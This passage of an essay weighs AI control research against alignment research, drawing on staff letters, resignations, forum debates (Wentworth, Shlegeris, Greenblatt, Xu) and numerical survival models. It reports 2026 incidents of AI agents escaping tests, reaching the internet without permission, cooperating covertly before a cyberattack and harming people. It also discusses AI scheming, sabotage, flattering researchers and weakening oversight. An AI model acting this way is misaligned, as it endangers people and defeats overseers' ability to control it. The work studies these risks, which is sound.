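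Staff can also use their power against caution. When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, pressure from employees and investors helped bring him back within five days (Fortune, 2025). According to Fortune, the crisis apparently stemmed from internal disagreements over safety. The employees may have had several motives for supporting his return.

Employees' influence also depends on their job. A company may fall behind its rivals if it loses someone who trains its leading models, but it could lose an alignment theorist without delaying any product. Safety researchers therefore have most influence when the people who build the models share their concerns. Even then, researchers can insist only on conditions they can check. Job applicants can see whether a company has published a policy or delayed a release, but it is much harder for them to judge the quality of a long-term research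 programme from outside.

The largest collective effort by staff was the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed it, by Nolan's count, asking for tools to slow automated AI development. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* covers the letter alongside the first reports of models escaping from internal tests at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The letter was addressed to the US government, which makes sense in a race because a slowdown that binds every company does not put the signatories' own employers at a disadvantage. Signing also required much less of employees than threatening to resign, since they took a public position on speed but did not commit to leaving a company that kept accelerating. They did not ask for a particular split of funding between alignment and control.

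Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to concerns like these. The pauses also followed serious incidents that both companies had to investigate, so it is hard to tell how much the letter contributed.

### Dismissals, shares and secrets

OpenAI showed the limits of employees' influence on 1 October 2026, when it dismissed three employees whom Bot Mutiny describes as safety researchers. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. TechCrunch's report on Robinson's resignation, which Bot Mutiny summarises, did not link his departure to the dismissals.

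An AI company has good reasons to keep some information from thieves and rivals. But even a justified dismissal can discourage other staff from raising concerns, because they may not know exactly what the three dismissed employees did or what is allowed. Whether OpenAI punished dissent depends on what information the three shared, who they shared it with, and whether the company treated similar breaches by product staff the same way.

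Executives also decide which subjects are open to debate, so researchers may have a say in how a model is tested but not in who uses it. The Decoder reported that after employees raised concerns about OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon, Altman told them they did not "get to weigh in" on whether particular military strikes were good or bad.

Pay can discourage people from leaving or speaking out. Companies give staff shares that vest, meaning the employee fully owns them only after working there for a certain time. Coxon said Anthropic required six months, and he left two months before his shares would have vested. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he had criticised just as strongly, so the warning was against his financial interest there too.

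Most employees have more to lose. In September, Anthropic was preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion, and a researcher who had doubts might reasonably have waited. Once a company is listed, the shares may have the opposite effect, since people who can sell them lose less by resigning. Vesting also makes the testimony harder to judge. Newcomers risk less by speaking because they own little, but they have also seen little, while a colleague who has seen ten releases may have a fortune at stake.

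A financial interest in the company isn't always selfish. One Anthropic employee has described a legally binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity, the most that the company's matching scheme covers. Someone who makes such a pledge may want Anthropic to prosper so that they can fund good causes, including AI safety, but they would still have a reason to look for arguments that the company should continue.

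Legal duties can silence former employees. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, or risk losing vested shares. OpenAI then abandoned these terms. Aaronson wrote at the time that he would never want to sign such an agreement. The following month, current and former staff of AI companies published a warning letter. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was important, and it set up an anonymous hotline for employees' concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. A hotline makes it safer to tell the company about a problem, but the public still learns of it only if the company discloses it. Executives already knew of the concern raised by the two employees who warned about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack.

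### Whether to leave

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped to found modern AI, calls on safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. He addresses researchers who trained with him or learned from his work. He writes that he played down colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that somebody would find a solution in time, but he could no longer believe this after ChatGPT's release.

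Bengio calls this motivated reasoning, which means accepting a conclusion because one wants it to be true. Shaya Zarkesh has written a letter about motivated reasoning at Anthropic. The charge is hard for insiders to answer, because a person would say "I do more good here" whether they had weighed the matter honestly or merely wanted to keep an interesting and well-paid job. However, people who have given up such a job also have a reason to believe they were right to leave. Motivated reasoning makes both groups' judgements less reliable without showing which group is mistaken.

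Miles Brundage advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI until he resigned in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he still writes that working there is among the most impactful things most people could do, and that every role matters, as does the care with which someone does it. According to Coxon, many at Anthropic believe that no rival will act as responsibly as they do, so they have the best chance of building very powerful AI safely. If staff at several companies believe this about themselves, they will all keep racing to build it.

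The effect of a resignation depends largely on who replaces the person leaving. Suppose a safety team has ten members, eight of whom would object to a careless release. If four of those eight resign and the company replaces them with people who would stay quiet, the team loses half its objectors. The result may be better if the four join an outside organisation that can publish its findings, as Benton did by moving to METR.

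Bengio's advice is easier to defend for people who train models than for people who test or restrain them, unless the safety team mainly serves to reassure the public. When Coxon left, Anthropic lost someone who had helped to make its models more capable, whereas a departing alignment researcher might have made them safer. Some alignment and control research is also difficult to do without access to the most advanced models.

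### Who gets heard

People who resign in protest are probably not typical of their colleagues. They tend to be more worried, and they need enough savings or other job offers to leave. People who stay are also a selected group, because the most disillusioned have left and the rest have reasons to think well of their decision to stay. Some who stay are torn. An Anthropic researcher told the New Yorker in February that he often wondered if "maybe we should just stop" (also quoted in Tech Brew).

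Kokotajlo's figures can illustrate how much the findings depend on who is asked. If all 14 people who left OpenAI's AGI safety work thought the company neglected safety, and four of the 16 who remained agreed, 60% of the original group would hold that view. A journalist who spoke only to former staff would find that all of them held it, while a survey of the remaining staff would give a figure of 25%.

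Publicity distorts the picture further. Lichtenberg (2026) observes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day, although researchers had been giving similar warnings for years. The size of the audience reflects the public mood after a summer of incidents more than the quality of the evidence. The July letter is harder to dismiss because current employees at several companies signed it, but people who disagreed had no equivalent letter to sign.

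An anonymous survey of everyone at a company, including product engineers and recent leavers, would be more informative. It could ask each person how they would divide a fixed safety budget between alignment, control and other work, and how they think their company divides it now. An independent reviewer with access to the real figures could then check their estimates of the current division.

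## The dispute over relying on safeguards

AI company employees have rarely weighed control against alignment in public, but safety researchers have argued about it at length, mostly on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. They disagree about where an additional researcher or grant would do the most good. A company dividing its safety budget faces the same choice, but it also has commercial incentives.

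### The case for putting control first

Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* argues that developers can apply control measures now, without waiting for a solution to alignment. The argument covers early systems useful enough to transform the economy or scientific research. Redwood thinks adequate protections for these systems need no fundamental breakthrough.

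Redwood also considers control easier to check than alignment. A bank can find out whether a cashier can open the vault alone far more easily than whether the cashier is honest. Similarly, a company can test whether a model is able to defeat the company's safeguards more easily than it can test the model's aims, because a model with bad aims has a reason to behave well whenever it suspects a test. This advantage shrinks if the model can also hide its abilities.

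The protections might give companies time to solve alignment. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) describes a plan in case governments fail to agree on a pause. The leading safety-minded companies would pause together for as long as their lead over the next competitor lasted, perhaps two months or six, and use that time for alignment research with the help of AI just short of superintelligence. They would need good control over these models because they would be relying on very powerful systems whose aims nobody had verified.

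Mark Xu's *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* applies the argument to careers. Xu works mostly on theoretical alignment, so is recommending a field other than their own. Xu argues that people should move between alignment and control until an extra researcher would reduce the risk of disaster equally in both. Because control is neglected and progress looks feasible, Xu guesses that the post's readers should be split roughly 50/50 between the two, and that a reader working on alignment has about a 45% chance of doing more good in control. These figures are consistent if about 91 in every 100 readers work on alignment, since 41 of those 91 would have to move to reach an even split.

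Xu calls the even split a naive guess, and it describes the readers of one forum, not the staff of any company. A company that already had most of its safety engineers on monitoring could apply the same rule and conclude that some should move to alignment.

In the discussion of Xu's post, Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt recalled more direct advice to companies. Suppose a company has two teams, one much more competent than the other. It needs one team to try to ensure that new models are not scheming, which means deliberately working against their developers, and the other to ensure that the company could contain a model that was. For risks over the next eight years, Redwood would assign the stronger team to containment, because it thinks the quality of that work makes more difference.

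Another commenter objected that much research helps with both jobs, so the field doesn't divide neatly in two. Greenblatt agreed and thought it more useful to classify a company's reasons for believing it is safe, much as Stelling and colleagues separate control arguments from alignment arguments.

### Wentworth's objection

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), John Wentworth accepts that control could stop some early AI systems from sabotaging their developers, but argues that such sabotage accounts for only a small part of the danger.

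The argument uses a simplified future in which companies first build early transformative AI, with roughly human ability, and later build superintelligence. Wentworth expects superintelligence to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless somebody solves several hard alignment problems beforehand. Supporters of control hope to use the early AI to solve them. The early AI's most important failure would then be to leave those problems unsolved, which could happen even if it had no bad intentions.

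Wentworth calls the likely cause "slop", meaning work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. In this scenario, a company asks its early AI how to align superintelligence and gets a plausible answer. The alignment team cannot test the answer properly, because the team has only worked with weaker models and building a superintelligence to try it might kill everyone. The company adopts the answer, builds the stronger system and discovers the mistake too late.

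Several versions of this story depend on how the company works. Its leaders may never ask the alignment team to work on superintelligence, or may want the team mainly to make the project look responsible. A large organisation may simplify a good solution when putting it into practice, and the result may not work. The AI may flatter the team with clever arguments for ideas its members already like. In another version, somebody correctly shows that the AI isn't scheming, and colleagues take this as evidence that the AI's research is sound.

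An AI that produces poor alignment research may still succeed at making itself more powerful, so its poor research does not necessarily mean that superintelligence will arrive later. Mistakes in alignment research take longer to come to light. Engineers can often tell within days whether a change has made a model better at programming, and discard the changes that fail. They have no such test for a plan to align a system that does not exist yet. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, work with a quick measure of success is likely to advance faster.

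Wentworth thinks that adding more stages between early AI and superintelligence doesn't solve the problem, because each generation would have to help align the next. Wentworth also doesn't expect lessons from early systems to carry over reliably. For example, if a future AI reasoned by producing something like the written records of a whole society, nobody could read more than a tiny fraction of them. Some members of that society would probably be discussing deception even if the society as a whole was harmless.

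Other researchers share the premise that the worst danger comes later. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), considered most current models fairly well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), argued that the main difficulty in restricting what an advanced AI can do is blocking strategies that humans could not have thought of. Neither point shows that slop is the most likely cause of disaster, a claim Wentworth supports with a scenario rather than data.

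A critic argued that the first three items on Wentworth's list of ways to fail are problems of leadership or organisation that no technical research can prevent, and that the rest threaten alignment research as much as control. Wentworth replied that technical understanding helps organisations. Electrical engineering, for example, is understood well enough that companies can coordinate around it and regulators can base rules on it. But such understanding would not help with a chief executive who never consults the safety team. Wentworth also conceded that other kinds of safety research share some of the same weaknesses, so the slop argument is partly a case against practical safety research in general.

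### A partial plan

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood called Wentworth's post a reasonable account of control's main limits, but did not see it as a reason to devote less than about 20% of safety research to control. He wrote that control "isn't a complete game plan and doesn't claim to be". Redwood expects that making systems far beyond human ability safe will require alignment, or some other method that does more than restrict and monitor them from outside. It wants companies to delay building such systems for as long as weaker AI can do the essential work.

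Shlegeris argues that if an early AI escaped or sabotaged a company's research, the alignment work that Wentworth wants would also suffer. He also counts getting useful research out of an uncooperative AI as part of control, though researchers had so far worked mostly on the simpler problem of preventing disasters.

Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their main disagreement but had not argued it out. Wentworth thinks scheming by early AI is either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris thinks the opposite. Until somebody settles that question, a company cannot justify a particular budget split by citing either of them.

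Wei Dai, replying to Xu, doubted that control would buy useful time. Controlled AI could help with the parts of alignment that are easy to check, but people would still be stuck on the philosophical parts, where they could not trust its work. Companies would then probably use that AI to control the next, more capable one, and control would become more fragile with each generation.

Greenblatt's answer was to aim for something less ambitious than aligning superintelligence. If people could align AI that was somewhat better than the best human experts, well enough to trust its judgement on what to do next, that AI could take over the harder problem. Greenblatt thought it would be difficult but possible to use huge amounts of AI labour for experiments and tests, and so become 95% confident of having reached this point. Even without that confidence, such work might cut the risk of falling short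 to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Greenblatt added that a 5% chance of being wrong would still be objectively unreasonable. A pause might also be much easier to argue for once very powerful AI existed, although it would cost more and involve more competitors.

The claim that control is easy to evaluate has proved less useful than Redwood hoped. Shlegeris regretted focusing on black-box control, which relies only on a model's behaviour, rather than white-box control, which also uses its internal workings. Black-box control had seemed better suited to a clear and cautious argument for safety, but Shlegeris came to think that companies probably would not make such arguments before deploying their models. Being able to test a safeguard helps only if the company runs a demanding test and acts on the result.

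### The two stages in numbers

A reader of Wentworth's post put invented numbers into the two-stage story and reached the opposite conclusion. The reader assumed a 10% chance of catastrophe in the early stage and 99% in the later one. Humanity has to survive both, so its overall chance of survival is 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.9%. An extra billion dollars for control cuts the early risk to 5%, while the same money for alignment cuts the later risk to 98%. The lower half of the table repeats the calculation for a later risk of 20%, which the same alignment money cuts to 10%.

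| Where the extra money goes | Chance of surviving the early stage | Chance of surviving the later stage | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Later risk of 99%** | | | |
| Nowhere | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Control | 95% | 1% | 0.95% |
| Alignment | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| **Later risk of 20%** | | | |
| Nowhere | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Control | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Alignment | 90% | 90% | 81% |

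If the risk at the later stage is 99%, money spent on alignment adds 18 times as much to the chance of survival as money spent on control. If that risk is 20%, alignment adds 9 percentage points and control adds 4. Control adds 80 times as much as it does in the 99% case because people who survive the early stage have a good chance of surviving the later one too.

The reader concluded that both deserve billions of dollars. Even in the pessimistic case, the 0.05 percentage points from control correspond to about 4 million lives in a world of 8 billion people, at roughly $250 per life. But a company or donor with only $1 billion to spend would still have to choose between them.

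The ranking depends partly on the relative sizes of the early and later risks. Halving an early risk of 10% multiplies the overall chance of survival by about 1.06, whatever the later risk is, and eliminating it would multiply that chance by only 1.11. If the early risk were 40% and the later risk 20%, halving the early risk would raise survival from 48% to 64%, while halving the later risk would raise it only to 54%. Wentworth considers 2% to 20% a sensible range for the chance that early AI schemes successfully. If the later risk were 99% and the same money still brought it down to 98%, control would not rank ahead at any early risk in that range.

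The comparison also depends on how much the money would achieve in each field, which nobody has measured. The reader assumed that progress was about equally easy in both. If a billion dollars spent on alignment cut the later risk only from 20% to 16%, the chance of survival would be 75.6%, slightly less than with control funding. In the pessimistic case, alignment funding would do worse than control funding only if it achieved less than about an eighteenth of what the reader assumed.

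Xu and Wentworth disagreed about this assumption too. Wentworth would rather have a thousand people attempt the main bottleneck, each with little chance of success, than have them make steady progress on something else. Xu answered that researchers are bad at predicting where a bottleneck will be, so they should try several approaches and find out. Xu thought the size of a risk mattered less than how much one more person could reduce it.

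The multiplication also assumes that the stages are independent. If AI that people controlled in the early stage did useful alignment research, spending on control would reduce the later risk too. In the optimistic case, control spending would match alignment spending if it also cut the later risk from 20% to about 15%. In the pessimistic case, a fourfold cut like the one Greenblatt hopes for would reduce the later risk to about 25% and raise overall survival to about 71%, far above any other result in that half of the table. Success with control could also make companies careless. If that raised the later risk from 20% to more than about 24%, humanity would have been safer without the extra control work.

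### Making a misaligned model easier to deploy

Wei Dai also objected that better control makes AI more useful, which speeds up the race and makes a pause harder to arrange. With good enough protections, a company that finds its model untrustworthy can keep selling it and put off finding out what is wrong, when it might otherwise have withdrawn the model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would risk using such a model on only ten projects, each with a 0.5% chance of serious sabotage. The chance of serious sabotage on at least one project is then about 5%. New protections reduce the chance to 0.1% per project, and the company responds by using the model on 100 projects. The overall chance rises to almost 10%. The protections make the company safer only if it uses the model on fewer than about 50 projects, five times the original number.

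Greenblatt replied that extra control research was unlikely to have much commercial value. If everyone who might do it worked on making AI more capable instead, they might speed up progress by about 5%, and control research should speed it up far less. But Greenblatt allowed that if models were obviously scheming and therefore unproductive to use, control would increase deployment, both by making them useful and by making people feel safe enough to take more risk.

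Events in 2026 came closer to that exception. After the attack on Hugging Face, new safeguards helped OpenAI resume work with models of a kind that had already misbehaved. Whether those safeguards increased the danger depends on what OpenAI would have done without them, as with Anthropic's classifiers.

If control makes models more profitable, companies have a reason to pay for it themselves, and outside researchers may only replace company spending. Control that doesn't raise profits gives companies little reason to deploy more. Outside researchers can therefore reduce the risk that their work encourages deployment by choosing control work that no company would pay for, such as protections for internal tests.

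Shlegeris thought the same objection applied to almost anything that gives developers more options. It applies to RLHF, which also makes models more useful. The objection is therefore a stronger reason to slow AI development than to prefer alignment to control.

Safeguards protect people only while a company keeps them working. Anthropic failed to notice a gap in its weapons classifiers for eleven months, and OpenAI left some internal tests without the monitoring it used elsewhere. A thief who copied a model would also leave the safeguards behind, whereas good aims would stay with the model, at least until somebody retrained it. A company that relies on safeguards is trusting its future managers to maintain them when money or time is short.

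Companies might also cite control as a reason to build systems that are too capable for control to work. Greenblatt agreed that this could happen, but expected such companies to find another excuse without this one. Greenblatt thought the best precaution was more work on testing protections, so that outsiders can point to a clear failure when a company relies on those protections for too long.

### Hiding the warning signs

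GabrielKS, in *The Warning Shot vs. Doom Balance Is Better for White-Box Control* (2026), takes the argument that preventing small failures reduces the pressure to prevent large ones and applies it to control. If control will not work on later, more dangerous models, its only effect may be to remove the warnings that small failures provide. On this view, OpenAI would have been mistaken to have protections strong enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack did fairly little damage and was an effective warning.

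*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how the attack and other incidents intensified concern about safety, as warnings of existential risk and calls to slow down reached a wider public. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action to prevent a repeat.

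But much of the response consisted of more safeguards. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, observes that companies quickly locked their systems down, while their ability to detect a loss of control lagged behind what AI could do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also added safeguards after AI agents took sustained action against real people during one of its hacking tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened its security and monitoring, and was able to resume most of the work by about the start of October, once the new safeguards were ready.

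When a reader raised the objection under Wentworth's post, Shlegeris replied that it also applies to alignment research, because training that removes a model's minor faults also removes visible reasons to worry about deeper ones. The reader agreed about ordinary training methods but not about research that would give an AI the right goals. Shlegeris added that control can catch an AI attempting something harmful, which provides a warning without anyone being harmed.

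Greenblatt replied to the same objection that nobody can know in advance whether a failure will be small, and that an AI that wanted power would try to avoid giving people a useful warning. Greenblatt generally disliked the idea of letting bad things happen because they might do some good, but had some sympathy for researchers who chose not to work on preventing lesser harms for this reason. Greenblatt thought companies should still have to deal with risks of every size.

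A blocked attempt can serve as a warning only if somebody acts on it. Greenblatt and Shlegeris argued in January 2024 that models are substantially less likely to succeed in escaping once their company has caught them trying. Valentine (2026), in *Wargames inform present policy, not future incident response*, calls their essay remarkably prescient but doubts that its analysis helped in handling the 2026 incidents. Greenblatt and Shlegeris's claim is also open to doubt, since OpenAI's tests continued for weeks after staff first saw an agent reach the internet without permission in late May.

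The public learned even later. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) dates OpenAI's first substantial disclosure to the end of July and says the full seriousness emerged only in August. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien are committed opponents of building superintelligence, but the dates support the narrower point that an incident noticed inside the company led to much less change than an attack on another company. The reader who debated with Shlegeris also thought a company might keep using a model after catching it attempting something very bad.

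This is a better argument for requiring companies to report the attempts they block than for keeping their protections weak. Regulators and outside reviewers could learn from those reports, much as safety engineers learn from near misses. The reports would probably frighten people less than a real attack, so even a strict reporting rule would provide only part of the warning that an attack would.

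GabrielKS argues that the objection counts more against black-box control than against white-box control. The objection is to fixes that will stop working as models improve, so it is weaker against safeguards that will last longer.

### Oversight is getting harder

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported AISI's finding that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than AISI had expected.

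This strengthens Wentworth's case in one respect, because control's supporters want it to gain time, and it will gain less if the protections weaken as AI improves. A company also cannot assume that a safeguard tested on this year's model will work on next year's. METR attributed today's low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, so oversight may be weakening just as companies come to need it more.

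Supporters of control can draw a different lesson from the same finding. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) argues that oversight matters more than ever because nobody has solved alignment. AISI researchers had warned in May that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode without effective intervention, which implies that intervention can still help. If so, control research is urgent now and may be less productive later.

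Putting everyone on alignment instead would not avoid the problem, because alignment researchers also need to see what a model does and why to find out whether their training has worked. The model's written reasoning, which exposed the cheating at OpenAI, is one way to see this. If that reasoning becomes less reliable, a company will find it harder both to correct a model's aims and to contain the model.

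In the two-stage calculation, weaker oversight both makes the early stage more dangerous and makes spending on control less effective. Suppose the early risk rose to 30%, and a billion dollars could reduce it only to 20%. With a later risk of 20%, spending the money on control would give a 64% chance of survival. Spending it on alignment to cut the later risk to 10% would give 63%. With a later risk of 99%, alignment would still give a clearly better chance of survival, 1.4% compared with 0.8%.
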